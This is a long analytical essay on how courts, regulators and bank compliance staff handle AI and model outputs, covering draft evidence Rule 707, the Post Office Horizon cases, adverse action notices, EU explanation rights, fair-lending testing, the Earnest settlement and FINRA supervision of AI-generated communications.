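In American federal courts, Rule 702 already requires a party offering an expert's opinion to show that the opinion is more likely than not based on sufficient facts, reliable methods and a reliable application of those methods to the case. If the expert used AI, the judge can examine that too. The rule leaves a gap when a party offers a model's output without an expert, perhaps through an employee who ran the system without knowing how it works.

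Proposed Rule 707 would apply the same standards to that output. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, published a version for comment in August 2025 and received more than 70 written comments. Some people thought the rule was premature. The NACDL (2026), which represents criminal defence lawyers, objected that it envisaged AI evidence without experts. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, replied that "the status quo already allows this" (Law360, *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*).

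The committee tries to satisfy both camps in its revised draft. The draft would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but in "exceptional circumstances" a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The opposing party would have to receive reasonable notice.

An accompanying note says that when nobody can explain a model, the judge should usually find that the party has not shown the method to be reliable. The party can overcome this by having an expert describe how the model was trained and by showing, for example through validation studies, that it makes few errors. The note also tells judges to consider whether the training data represent the people in the case, whether anyone independent of the developer has evaluated the system, and whether the output can be reproduced.

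If the bank offered the baker's score of 6.2% to prove that she was a poor risk, it would have to show that the model worked for people like her. That would be difficult if only 2% of the training loans had gone to sole traders. But the bank might offer the score only to show what its loan officer had in front of him when he refused her, and then it would not need to prove that the score was accurate. Much of the litigation over lending decisions may involve this second use, and Rule 707 would do little for applicants in those cases.

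The rule is a long way off. On 7 May 2026, the committee decided not to publish the revised draft until technology experts had looked at it. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version could take effect for more than three years. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reported that the experts who spoke to the committee on 15 October struggled to separate AI-generated conclusions from the ordinary use of software. The draft's definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions for objectives set by people, which might include a spreadsheet that forecasts sales. By 3 November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project, according to Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026).

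Ontario is moving faster. Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026), by a member of the subcommittee that worked on the proposals, says they would require parties to disclose the AI system, its training methods and the prompts. A litigant who used a commercial chatbot can save the prompts but has no way to find out much about its training, so a strict reading of the training requirement could exclude output from most of the tools people use.

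### The presumption that computers work

English courts start from almost the opposite position, presuming that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. If a defendant produces such evidence, the prosecution has to prove that the computer was working properly. Until 2000, a prosecutor in England and Wales who relied on a computer record always had to prove this. Parliament repealed that requirement after the Law Commission, which reviews the law, advised that it had become impractical.

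The Post Office prosecutions showed the harm this could do. Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, reported shortfalls in branch accounts that did not exist. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people who ran or worked in post office branches, mostly of theft, fraud or false accounting. One of them, Seema Misra, went to prison in 2010 while pregnant, after her lawyers had repeatedly asked for more information about Horizon's faults.

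In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute in May 2024. A public inquiry reported in July 2025 that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of the scandal.

The presumption was one cause, and the Post Office's failure to disclose what it knew about the faults was another. The old rule was not much of a safeguard either. In a 1993 shoplifting case, the House of Lords held that a store detective who knew the tills could testify that they were working. A confident Post Office manager might have satisfied a court in the same way. The more serious fault of the presumption is that it requires defendants to find evidence that only their accuser and its supplier have.

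In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for views on changing the presumption in criminal cases. It proposed to exclude everyday digital material, such as text messages and photographs, which would otherwise overwhelm the courts with arguments about phones.

A machine learning model can also work properly and still be wrong. Horizon had bugs that a programmer could in principle find and fix. The baker's 6.2% may be exactly what the credit model should produce from her file, and still be weak evidence about a business unlike those it was trained on. Evidence that the computer was working properly would therefore not help a court decide whether to believe the score.

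### Would reliability be enough?

| Who relies on the output | Who can be questioned | What has to be tested | What has to be on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Delaware board | The officer or expert who presented it | That person's competence, and any reason to doubt the report | Minutes and board papers |
| An auditor | The auditor who signs, and the bank's staff | The data, and either the process or the result | Working papers that another auditor can follow |
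| A US federal court, under draft Rule 707 | Ordinarily an expert on the system | Training data, performance in similar cases, error rate | Enough to reproduce or audit the output |
| An English court, under the presumption | Nobody, unless the other side raises a doubt | Nothing, unless the other side raises a doubt | Nothing extra |

In Delaware, whether the law protects directors who relied on a forecast depends on how they behaved, not on whether the forecast proved right. The law protects directors who reasonably trusted a competent adviser even if her forecast was badly wrong, but it might not protect directors who blindly followed a chatbot that happened to be right.

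Auditors can accept an estimate mainly because independent figures or later events support it, but someone still has to judge that support and sign. Draft Rule 707 comes closest to allowing model output on reliability alone, since strong validation studies could replace the expert in exceptional circumstances. The baker's bank would struggle to produce such studies for applicants like her, because it never learns whether most of the people it refused would have repaid.

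Under the English presumption, a court assumes that the output is reliable without requiring an explanation or studies. Only the person against whom the output is used then has a reason to question it.

Courts accept some machines' results without hearing from a scientist each time. In Britain, for example, the government has to approve each type of breathalyser before the police can use its readings as evidence, so experts have already examined the method, and every device of that type should work the same way. A credit model could perhaps receive similar treatment if an independent body had tested it on the people it would be used to assess and nobody changed it afterwards. A language model that its vendor updates every month would not meet the second condition.

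## What reasons are owed to the person the decision affects?

A director or an auditor who doubts a model can ask the bank for its test results, but the baker will probably get only a letter. In the United States, the bank would have to tell her the main reasons it refused her. In the EU, she could ask how the bank used her data to reach its decision, at least if the decision counts as automated. In Britain, the financial regulator puts more weight on whether she understands what part AI played and what she can do next.

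### The American notice

An American lender that refuses credit must give the applicant an adverse action notice, which states the refusal and either gives the main reasons for it or tells her that she has a right to ask for them. This duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which Congress passed in 1974 to stop lenders discriminating by sex or marital status. In 1976, Congress added the right to reasons and extended the ban to race, age and other grounds. Under the U.S. Code's *Equal Credit Opportunity* (2021), a statement of reasons must give the specific reasons for the decision.

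The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes the detailed rules, known as Regulation B. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender cannot simply say that the applicant fell short of the lender's internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score. So a letter telling the baker only that her estimated risk was 6.2% and the limit was 5% would not be enough.

The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, also requires the reasons given to an applicant to accurately describe the factors the lender actually scored or considered. The lender may not leave out any principal reason. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is acceptable without "too short". A lender whose model scored the age of an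 applicant's car may have to give that as a reason, even if the applicant can't see what the car has to do with repaying a loan.

A reason can be close to the truth and still break the rule. ABA Banking Journal's *Compliance question of the month* (2026) discusses a bank that refused a mortgage to a non-permanent resident with a strong credit score and steady income because it doubted that the income would continue. The magazine advised against giving "insufficient income" as the reason, because the applicant's current income was sufficient, and suggested saying that the bank could not determine whether the income would continue. "Volatile turnover" in the baker's memo would have the same fault if her score depended on her debt and late payments.

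The source of the reasons depends on how the bank decided. If it automatically refuses everyone with an estimate above 5%, the reasons must come from the credit model. The bank might instead treat estimates between 4% and 7% as a grey band where the loan officer makes his own assessment. The notice must then give reasons from both the model and his assessment, and his reasons must relate to facts in the baker's record that he actually reviewed. If he read only the memo, he would struggle to claim that he had reviewed the volatility of her turnover.

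The baker's rights also depend on the size of her business. A sole trader with revenue of $1 million or less has nearly the same rights as a consumer, but the bank may refuse her by phone, and it may tell her about her right to reasons when she applies instead of when it refuses her. She then has 60 days after the refusal to ask for the reasons, and the bank has 30 days to reply. If the baker's bank had told her about this right only when she applied, the right would have expired four months before she complained, which she did after six months, and she might not have remembered having it. The bank could avoid this by putting the reasons in every refusal letter.

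### Do the CFPB's circulars still stand?

The CFPB applied these rules to machine learning in two circulars. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) took the position that a lender may not use a complex algorithm that prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons. A second circular, in 2023, warned against vague reasons. American Banker's *CFPB issues guidance on credit denials that use artificial intelligence* gives the Bureau's example of a lender that cuts a customer's credit limit because of how she spends her money. The lender would have to identify the spending that led to the cut, and "purchasing history" would be too general.

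The Bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. In its notice in the Federal Register (2025), the Bureau said it would avoid issuing guidance unless it is necessary and reduces the burden of compliance. According to the notice, the withdrawal is "not necessarily final", but the Bureau should not enforce or rely on the documents while it reviews them.

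In the notice, the Bureau did not specifically criticise either circular on credit notices. But it complained that much of its past guidance had conflicted with the statutes, and it criticised a 2023 opinion on fees for account information by name. NCLC, an American consumer law organisation, therefore goes slightly too far in *Federal Agency Interpretation* when it says the notice does not question the content of any of the documents.

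Even without the circulars, a lender cannot use a model's complexity as a defence for failing to give the actual reasons, because the commentary still requires them and the statute makes no exception for complicated models. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, the Bureau amended the regulation in April 2026, with effect from 21 July, but the main changes concern other matters. One of them removed the "effects test", under which a lending policy could be unlawful because of its effect on a protected group, even if the lender did not intend to discriminate. Applicants now have less protection against unintended discrimination under Regulation B, so accurate reasons may matter more to someone who suspects that a lender treated her differently on purpose.

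The withdrawal probably affects enforcement more than the rule itself. The Bureau said it was reducing its enforcement to what the statutes require, though it noted that other federal agencies and the states also have powers over lenders. National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* reports that the Bureau issued a Circular 2026-03 on 5 May 2026 with much the same message as Circular 2022-03. This needs confirmation from the Bureau, because the two circulars' numbers and subjects are so similar that the magazine may have confused them.

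### How a score becomes a list of reasons

A credit model may use 200 inputs, but a useful notice has room for about four reasons. So the bank sorts the inputs into groups in advance and gives each group a standard phrase, or reason code. When an applicant's score leads to a refusal, software uses a method such as SHAP to attribute part of the score to each input, then adds up the amounts in each group. It prints the phrases for the groups that counted most against the applicant.

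How the bank groups the inputs can change the order of the reasons. Suppose three inputs about the baker's overdraft each add 0.4 points to her estimated risk, and one about her cash reserves adds 0.9. If the bank treats each input separately, cash reserves come first. If it combines the three overdraft inputs, they add 1.2 points and come first.

The CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* contains sample forms, including some for business credit, and a lender that uses them properly meets the requirement. But the lender can't choose the nearest phrase on a form if its model scored something else.

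The choice of reference group can have a larger effect. The CFPB's commentary lets a bank give as reasons the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average, either for applicants who only just passed or for all applicants. It also allows another method if the results are substantially similar to those of either approach.

A simple scorecard illustrates the difference. More points are better, the pass mark is 228, and the baker scores 200.

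| Factor | Baker's points | Average of those who just passed | Baker's shortfall | Average of all applicants | Baker's shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | 20 | 32 | 12 | 38 | 18 |
| Late payments | 25 | 27 | 2 | 47 | 22 |
| Overdraft use | 30 | 38 | 8 | 40 | 10 |
| Time in business | 35 | 41 | 6 | 43 | 8 |
| Cash reserves | 40 | 43 | 3 | 46 | 6 |
| Change in turnover | 50 | 49 | None | 51 | 1 |
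| Total | 200 | 230 | | 265 | |

Late payments are the baker's main problem when the comparison is with all applicants, but they rank fifth when it is with applicants who barely passed, many of whom had also paid late but made up for it in other parts of their applications. A notice listing the top four reasons from the second comparison would therefore leave out late payments.

Suppose the late payments belong to someone else, and a clean record would have earned the baker 55 points. Her total would rise from 200 to 230, and she would get the loan. Yet the bank could use a method the commentary accepts and send her a notice that doesn't mention late payments.

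The bank can reduce this risk by testing each factor separately, which takes only a few extra runs of the model. If a clean payment record alone would have reversed the decision, the notice should mention late payments, even if they have little effect on average.

Hwang and colleagues found that attributions for complex models can also vary from run to run. The bank can at least check its reason codes against what the model does. It could take 500 past refusals, replace the values behind the printed reasons with ordinary ones, and rerun the model. It could then repeat the test on the same refusals, this time changing the values behind an equal number of reasons it had not printed. If the first set of changes reversed 430 refusals and the second reversed 60, the notices would have identified facts that mattered to the decisions. If the figures were 430 and 400, applicants would have learned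 little from the printed reasons about why the bank refused them.

### What a European applicant can ask for

The leading EU case is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025). A mobile phone operator refused a woman identified as CK a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit agency, had found her not creditworthy enough. The agency later gave her a score that suggested very good credit standing, and told her that it had given equal weight to certain social and demographic data about her.

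An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that the agency had not explained enough to CK. Although the agency then sent her nothing more, the Vienna authorities declined to enforce the ruling because they thought the agency had already met its duty. She sued, and a Vienna court asked the CJEU what the agency had to tell her.

The Vienna court's expert wanted the agency to disclose CK's data, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check whether the agency's account was true.

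In February 2025 the CJEU held that the GDPR gives people in CK's position a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. It must also let CK tell which of her data the agency used. The judges added that a company must explain the process even if it is complex. They suggested it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

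The word "actually" matters because the agency's first explanation was simple but did not fit the refusal. The judges held that the agency must explain the difference between the favourable score it had sent CK and the assessment that led the operator to turn her away. A company therefore can't meet its duty by clearly describing a process it did not use.

It is less clear how CK could find out whether a new explanation was true. She can obtain her own data under another part of the GDPR, but the CJEU did not give her an automatic right to everything on the expert's list. If a company says an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must show the material to the regulator or court, which decides how much the applicant may see. The CJEU ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever doing so would protect a trade secret.

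This seems a reasonable compromise, since a court can appoint an expert to check a formula that CK could not follow herself. But few people will pursue a case to that point. CK's dispute was over a €10 phone contract, and more than five years passed between the first Austrian ruling and the CJEU's.

The baker could rely on the ruling only if her refusal counts as an automated decision under the SCHUFA test. If her loan officer had carried out a real review, the bank could argue that it owed her no explanation under this part of the GDPR.

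Article 86 of the EU's AI Act is meant to cover more of these cases. It gives people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies when a company bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems, including most of those that assess people's creditworthiness. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe it has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. A human decision can qualify, so the baker might still be owed an explanation despite the loan officer's review. The article applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right.

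Applicants will have to wait for most of the benefit because an EU law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk uses such as credit scoring until 2 December 2027. It is also unclear how specific "the main elements of the decision" must be. A bank might say that it considered the baker's credit history, finances and business, but it could say the same to almost every applicant. She would be better off if courts read the article in light of the CK ruling and required the bank to say which facts about her affected its decision.

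### A clear account of the AI's role

According to Lewis Silkin, the FCA is less concerned with technical detail than with whether consumers understand when a firm is using AI, the AI's role and limitations, and what they can do if something goes wrong. The FCA criticises firms that give technical explanations customers cannot understand, exaggerate how reliable their systems are, or assume that AI-generated text is clear without testing it.

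A chart of SHAP values would not help most people who have just been refused a loan, but a bank can easily test whether customers understand a letter. It could show a draft to 50 people and ask them whether a person or a model had assessed the application, and how to request a review. If 30 of them wrongly thought that the loan officer had assessed the risk himself, the bank would need to rewrite the letter.

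But a clear account of the AI's role cannot reveal a mistake in one applicant's file. Suppose the bank refuses 1,000 people in a month and sends them all the same accurate, clear letter, explaining that a model estimated their risk, that the model can be wrong, and that they can ask a member of staff to look again. Because the letter is the same for everyone, the baker can't learn from it that the bank has recorded someone else's late payments under her name.

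The FCA could reply that the baker is offered a review, which might be enough if the reviewer phoned her and went through the entries with her. But if she has to start by saying what is wrong, she needs to know what information the bank relied on. She can ask for a copy of her data under data protection law, though she may not know which of several hundred entries mattered. The bank could solve this without any technical detail by telling her that late payments counted against her and listing them.

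### Understanding, contesting and changing

People want reasons for at least three purposes: to understand a decision, to contest it, and to learn what to change before they apply again. A single explanation may not serve all of them. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell distinguished these purposes in 2017, when they proposed counterfactual explanations.

| Aim | What the baker needs | What would be of little use |
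|---|---|---|
| Understanding the decision | The few facts that counted most, and the group with which the bank compared her | A list of all 200 inputs |
| Contesting it | The entries behind those facts, with dates and sources, and a person who can correct them | The phrase "late payments" on its own |
| Learning what to change | A change she can make, and how large it has to be | "Time in business", which she can only wait for |

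The American adverse action notice is mostly designed to help applicants understand a lender's decision. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Adverse Action Notice Requirements Under the ECOA and the FCRA* lists transparency in lending decisions as one of the notice's purposes. The notice also helps applicants contest a decision if the reasons are specific enough to check. It is less useful to applicants who want to improve their chances, because a lender can write "debt" without saying how much is too much. The CJEU gives more weight to contesting decisions, holding that the main purpose of the right to information about an automated decision is to let people express their view and challenge the result.

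Advice on what to change can make a decision harder to contest. If the bank wants its explanations to be practical, it may set the software to leave out facts that a customer can't change, such as past late payments. The bank would then advise the baker to reduce her debt, even if the late payments on her record were a mistake. She might spend 8,000 paying off a loan when she could have corrected the record with a phone call.

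Banks also worry that precise advice will help people game the model. If the baker knows exactly how much debt is acceptable, she could move some of it into her brother's name for a month. This is a strong reason to keep the details of a fraud model secret. It is weaker for loans, because most people who reduce their debt become safer borrowers, and the bank can check whether the debt has only moved. The bank may still have a good reason to describe the change in general terms, without the exact threshold.

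A bank that gives a precise target should say how long it will honour it. It could promise to accept the baker if she reduces her debt to 12,000 within three months and nothing else in her file gets worse. To keep that promise, it might have to score her with the old model even if it has introduced a new one by then. If it makes no such promise, it should tell her that reducing her debt may not be enough.

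The letter could cover all three aims in separate parts, with the main reasons first, then the entries behind them, then any advice. The entries are probably the most valuable part, and the bank can list them even if no one can explain the model. If the letter listed two late payments to a flour supplier in Leeds, the baker could tell the bank that she had never bought anything from that supplier.

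## How do compliance staff review decisions that no one can fully explain?

The baker can dispute the late payments only if the bank's letter lists them and she reads it. Many people in her position never complain. The bank's risk and compliance staff, known as its second line, therefore routinely review decisions, usually long before an outsider asks about them.

### From the judgment to the process

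When loan officers decided without a model, a reviewer could reread a file, decide what she would have done and ask the officer about any difference. She can still reread a file that a model scored, but she learns less from it. If she would have approved a loan that the model scored poorly, the model may have picked up a pattern she missed, and nobody can tell her which one. So she tends to check whether staff followed the approved process and whether the results as a whole pass the bank's tests, rather than whether the judgment was right.

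Reviewers can answer most questions about process from the records. They can check whether the bank ran the approved version of the model on the kind of loan it was meant for, and whether the model's input figures match the baker's accounts. They can also check whether the officer wrote down a reason and whether the letter gives the reasons that the model's output supports. Reviewers will agree on these answers more often than on a borderline loan.

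But the baker's refusal could pass all of these checks even though the late payments belonged to someone else. The approved model scored her correctly from the data it received, the officer signed, and the letter accurately gave late payments as a reason. A reviewer who checks only whether staff followed the process the bank designed may also never notice that the process is bad. And reviewers who stop judging loans will gradually get worse at it.

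The bank can limit this loss by having reviewers decide perhaps 20 files a month before they see the score, and phone the applicants about anything odd. That sample is too small to measure an error rate, but one call could reveal a fault that affects hundreds of files.

### Choosing which files to read

Suppose the bank makes 10,000 lending decisions a month and its reviewers have time to read 200 files. Officers overrode the model in 300 of them, so a purely random sample of 200 decisions would include only about six overrides. The reviewers therefore read more of the files where they expect mistakes.

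| Kind of file | Decisions | Files read | Errors found | Estimated errors in all such files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 300 | 60 | 6 | 30 |
| Estimates close to the 5% limit | 700 | 60 | 3 | 35 |
| Everything else | 9,000 | 80 | 1 | 113 |
| Total | 10,000 | 200 | 10 | 178 |

The reviewers found errors in 5% of the files they read, but they deliberately read more of the riskier ones, so the estimated rate for all decisions is only 1.8%, or 178 errors. That estimate is uncertain because more than half of it comes from one ordinary file, which represents about 112 others. If the reviewers had picked the file next to it, they might have estimated 65 errors.

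Weighting a sample towards high-risk files helps reviewers find errors but gives a poor estimate of how many there are overall. The weighting also reflects only the risks that someone has thought of, which is a reason to keep reviewing some ordinary files.

### Paired applications and second models

In a paired test, the bank copies an application, changes one fact and compares the results. For example, it could take 300 applications from men, change the first names to women's names, and run both versions through the credit model. The model always gives the same score to the same inputs, so any difference must come from the name. The scores will probably be identical, since few credit models use names. But identical scores are weak evidence that the model treats men and women equally, because it may use other facts that differ between them, such as gaps in employment.

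The test is more informative when it covers the whole process, including the memo and the loan officer. An officer who saw both versions might recognise them, so the bank has to assign the two versions at random to different officers. Suppose 276 of the 300 pairs get the same decision. In 18 of the other 24 pairs, the officers would lend to the man but not the woman, and in six they would lend to the woman but not the man. If the name made no difference, a split at least this uneven would happen about 2% of the time.

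Reviewers can also use the validators' simpler benchmark model to choose which files to examine. A plain logistic regression would have approved the baker. A reviewer who looked into why the two models disagreed would trace the disagreement to her recorded debt and late payments, and would have a reason to check both entries.

The number of overrides alone reveals little about whether they help. When an officer overrides the model, the reviewer should find out whether he had the authority to do so, what he knew that wasn't in the model's inputs, and whether he made the same exception for similar applicants. She can do this only if he wrote down his reason.

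### Approval rates in two groups

Reviewers can also compare outcomes across groups of applicants. Suppose the bank approves 600 of 1,000 applicants in one group and 180 of 400 in another. The approval rates are 60% and 45%, so the ratio of the second group's rate to the first's is 0.75.

To see whether chance could explain the gap, the reviewer compares it with its standard error, which measures how much the gap would typically vary if both groups had the same underlying approval rate. The bank approved 780 of all 1,400 applicants, or 55.7%:

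*z* = (0.60 − 0.45) / √[0.557 × 0.443 × (1/1,000 + 1/400)] = 0.15 / 0.029 ≈ 5.1

A gap of about five standard errors would arise by chance less than once in a million tests, so the bank can be almost certain that the approval rates really differ. It is less certain how much they differ. The 95% range for the ratio is about 0.67 to 0.85. American employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, and some lenders have borrowed that figure, although it is not a legal limit for lending. The true ratio could be above or below 0.8.

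The reviewer should look at the size of the gap as well as the number of standard errors. With 100,000 applicants split evenly between two groups, approval rates of 60% and 58.4% would also be about five standard errors apart.

Neither figure shows what caused the gap. Suppose the reviewer divides the 1,400 applicants by how much debt they have:

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Low debt | 525 of 750 approved (70%) | 105 of 150 approved (70%) |
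| High debt | 75 of 250 approved (30%) | 75 of 250 approved (30%) |
| All applicants | 600 of 1,000 approved (60%) | 180 of 400 approved (45%) |

Applicants with similar debts have the same chance of approval whichever group they belong to, and debt accounts for the whole gap in approval rates between the groups. This is good evidence against the suspicion that the bank treats the groups differently on purpose, but it doesn't settle whether the bank should give debt this much weight. Debt might predict default well in the first group and badly in the second, or another measure might predict default just as well for both groups and produce a smaller gap.

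The bank can test the second possibility by rebuilding the model without the suspect factor. If the new model approved 590 of the first group and 212 of the second, the ratio would rise to 0.90. If it also predicted defaults almost as well as the old model, the bank would find it hard to justify keeping the old one.

Regulation B generally forbids American lenders to ask applicants about race except for mortgages, so analysts estimate it from surnames and addresses. Errors in those estimates can make a racial gap look smaller or larger than it is.

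### A lender that did not test

In July 2025, the student lender Earnest Operations agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle a case over its lending models. Earnest denies the allegations in the settlement document, the *Assurance of Discontinuance* from the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office.

Earnest's model for refinancing student loans began as a scorecard for which staff chose the variables and weights. Until September 2017, one of the variables was the Cohort Default Rate, the average loan default rate associated with an applicant's college. The Attorney General alleged that this variable penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. Under a separate rule, which it used until June 2023, Earnest automatically refused anyone without at least a green card.

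Earnest's written policy required a senior credit officer or a committee to approve exceptions to the model's recommendations, but until 2018 loan staff could make exceptions at their own discretion. For example, an applicant with a job at a top law firm might get a better rate than their score indicated. Earnest had no policy on how staff should decide or record these exceptions, and it later built another model at least partly to replicate the earlier decisions.

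According to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, Earnest had not tested its models for unequal effects, examined what individual variables contributed to those effects, or checked its staff's decisions for unfair treatment. Its policy required someone to certify to the compliance officer that each new lending criterion was fair, but the officer never received a certificate.

Much of this had little to do with opacity. Anyone at Earnest who opened the scorecard could see that it included the college's default rate, but they couldn't tell from the weight whom it affected. Some tests would also have missed the problem. An analyst who compared only applicants from colleges with similar default rates might have found equal approval rates and cleared the model, because she would have adjusted for the factor that caused the gap.

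The model's opacity did affect the refusal notices. When the software failed to generate a reason, as it sometimes did, an employee who could not see inside the model had to work out why it had refused the applicant. When the right reason was missing from a drop-down menu, staff picked another.

Under the settlement, Earnest must test its models every year, and again after events such as an update or a credible complaint from an employee. It must keep an inventory of each model's training data, parameters, dates of use and test results, and keep records of each lending decision for four years. It may no longer use the Cohort Default Rate or a college's rank. It must also adopt "methods to ensure the use of interpretable models". This requirement goes beyond anything in the federal guidance on model risk, but the settlement never defines "interpretable".

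### Disparate impact in late 2026

The case against Earnest relied heavily on disparate impact, the theory that a lender needs an adequate justification for a neutral policy that disproportionately harms a protected group. American federal agencies have largely abandoned this theory for lending, and the CFPB has removed the effects test, which is based on it, from Regulation B.

The CFPB now reads the Equal Credit Opportunity Act as banning only intentional discrimination. It has closed every open examination and investigation that relied on disparate impact, according to Legal 500's *CFPB Releases Annual Fair Lending Report For 2025* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission announced in August that it would stop bringing disparate-impact claims.

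Two lawsuits challenge the amended regulation, which remains in force. The plaintiffs in the first, in Washington, did not ask the judge to suspend the regulation while the case continues, and the two sides will file arguments until 12 January 2027 (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026). *CFPB Says Anti-Bias Rule Rollback Tracks Fair Lending Law* (Perera, 2026) reports that the Bureau has told the judge the challenge is mostly a disagreement over policy. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second lawsuit in Boston on 29 October, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026).

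Mortgage lenders are in a different position because the Fair Housing Act also applies to them. The Supreme Court held 5–4 in 2015 that people can bring disparate impact claims under that Act. The housing department proposed removing its own disparate impact rule in January 2026 (Consumer Finance Monitor, *HUD Proposes to Remove Its Fair Housing Act Disparate Impact Rule*, 2026), but that would not overturn the ruling.

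State law may differ too. Legal 500's *Consumer Finance Regulatory And Litigation News And Trends* (2026) reports that fourteen state attorneys general have reaffirmed their commitment to disparate impact protections. Massachusetts brought its case against Earnest under a state law against unfair and deceptive practices. Some of its allegations depended on breaches of the federal Act, so they would be weaker if the courts accept the CFPB's reading. The allegation that using the models without testing them was unfair might survive.

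A lender that stopped testing approval rates by group would therefore take a considerable risk, especially if it lends in several states. It would also lose a way to detect deliberate discrimination by its staff, which federal law still forbids. In October 2026, Britain's FCA published examples of good practice that include testing how customers with different characteristics fare, National Law Review reports.

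### Messages and recommendations to investors

American broker-dealers, which trade securities for customers, have a specific duty to supervise their staff. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry body that regulates them, requires each firm to have a supervisory system reasonably designed for its business. A separate rule requires communications with the public to be fair, balanced, and not misleading. In *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026), FINRA repeats that a firm is responsible for its communications whether a person or an AI system generated them.

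Under the rule on communications, a written message that goes to more than 25 retail customers within 30 days is a retail communication. A principal (a qualified supervisor) generally has to approve it before the firm uses it, unless it makes no recommendation and promotes nothing, or is part of an interactive online discussion. A message to 25 or fewer retail customers in that period is correspondence, which the firm can review more flexibly.

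Generative AI fits badly into these categories. Suppose an adviser asks a language model to email 400 customers about the same bond fund, and it adapts each email to the customer's age and savings. The firm could argue that it sent 400 separate emails, while a regulator might see one advertisement with 400 variations. If a principal had to approve every version, at three minutes each, the review would take 20 hours.

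In July 2026, FINRA proposed replacing the general requirement for prior approval with risk-based written procedures, and it took comments until 11 September. Each firm would decide which retail communications a principal must approve beforehand, based on factors such as how complex the product is, whether the message recommends it and whether the message appears tailored to an individual. The firm would also have to keep evidence that it follows its procedures. The emails about the bond fund would probably still warrant prior review because they promote a product and use personal details, while a notice about holiday opening hours would not.

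Recommendations need a further check because an accurate email can still recommend the wrong investment. Examiners at the Securities and Exchange Commission plan to look at whether firms' algorithms give advice that suits investors' profiles, according to National Law Review's *The SEC's 2027 Examination Priorities* (2026). A compliance officer can do a similar check without understanding the algorithm. She could compare 200 recommendations with the customers' ages, savings and tolerance for losses, and investigate any pattern, such as risky funds recommended to people about to retire.

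FINRA's *GenAI*, the section on generative AI in its 2026 oversight report, suggests that firms store prompts and outputs, track which version of a model they used and when, and have people regularly check outputs for errors and bias. A firm that ignored these suggestions would struggle to supervise its use of AI. National Law Review's *Internal Reviews Covering the Use of AI by FINRA Associated Persons* points out that employees may use personal versions of chatbots outside the tools their firm has approved, which the firm's logs would miss.

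### Closing a money-laundering alert

Banks use software to flag payments that might involve the proceeds of crime. An analyst investigates each alert and either closes it or passes it on, which may lead the bank to file a report with the authorities. Suppose a café in Ohio deposits $9,000 in cash on each of three days in one week. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, so the owner may be splitting up a larger sum to avoid a report, which is a crime. A language model reads the account history and advises the analyst to close the alert because cafés are busy before Christmas.

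If the analyst writes only "agreed with AI recommendation", a reviewer has nothing to check. A useful note would give the facts the analyst verified, such as that the café had deposited similar amounts in the same week of the previous two years and that its card sales had risen along with its cash. It would also keep the model's recommendation separate from the analyst's findings and record the model's version and inputs. The reviewer could then tell whether the analyst had looked beyond the first explanation.

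In October 2025, the banking agencies and FinCEN, the Treasury unit that receives suspicious activity reports, clarified that the law does not require a bank to document a decision not to file one. Banks still have a good reason to require notes when an analyst closes an alert. Unlike a refused borrower, who may ask questions, a money launderer will not complain that an alert was wrongly closed, and the bank seldom learns later whether the money was criminal.

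The second line therefore has to create its own test. It could give 400 closed alerts to experienced investigators without showing them the model's advice or the analyst's decision. If the investigators would have pursued eight of the alerts, or 2%, that would suggest that about 400 of the 20,000 alerts closed in a year deserved more work, with a 95% range of roughly 170 to 780. Some of the eight may only reflect ordinary disagreement between investigators, so the bank should also have two investigators review the same alerts independently.

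The Federal Reserve's April 2026 guidance on model risk, which replaced a 2021 statement on models for detecting money laundering, covers only part of this work. It excludes generative AI and simple rules with no statistical theory behind them. If a fixed rule flags every cash deposit between $8,000 and $10,000 and a language model recommends which alerts to close, the guidance covers neither the rule nor the model.

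### Using AI to review AI

No compliance department can read every email, memo and alert that these systems produce, so firms have begun to use AI to review them too. FINRA accepts that generative AI tools can be part of a reasonable supervisory system if the firm vets, tests and monitors them. Some commenters on its rules argued that requiring a principal's approval was hard to reconcile with extensive review by AI.

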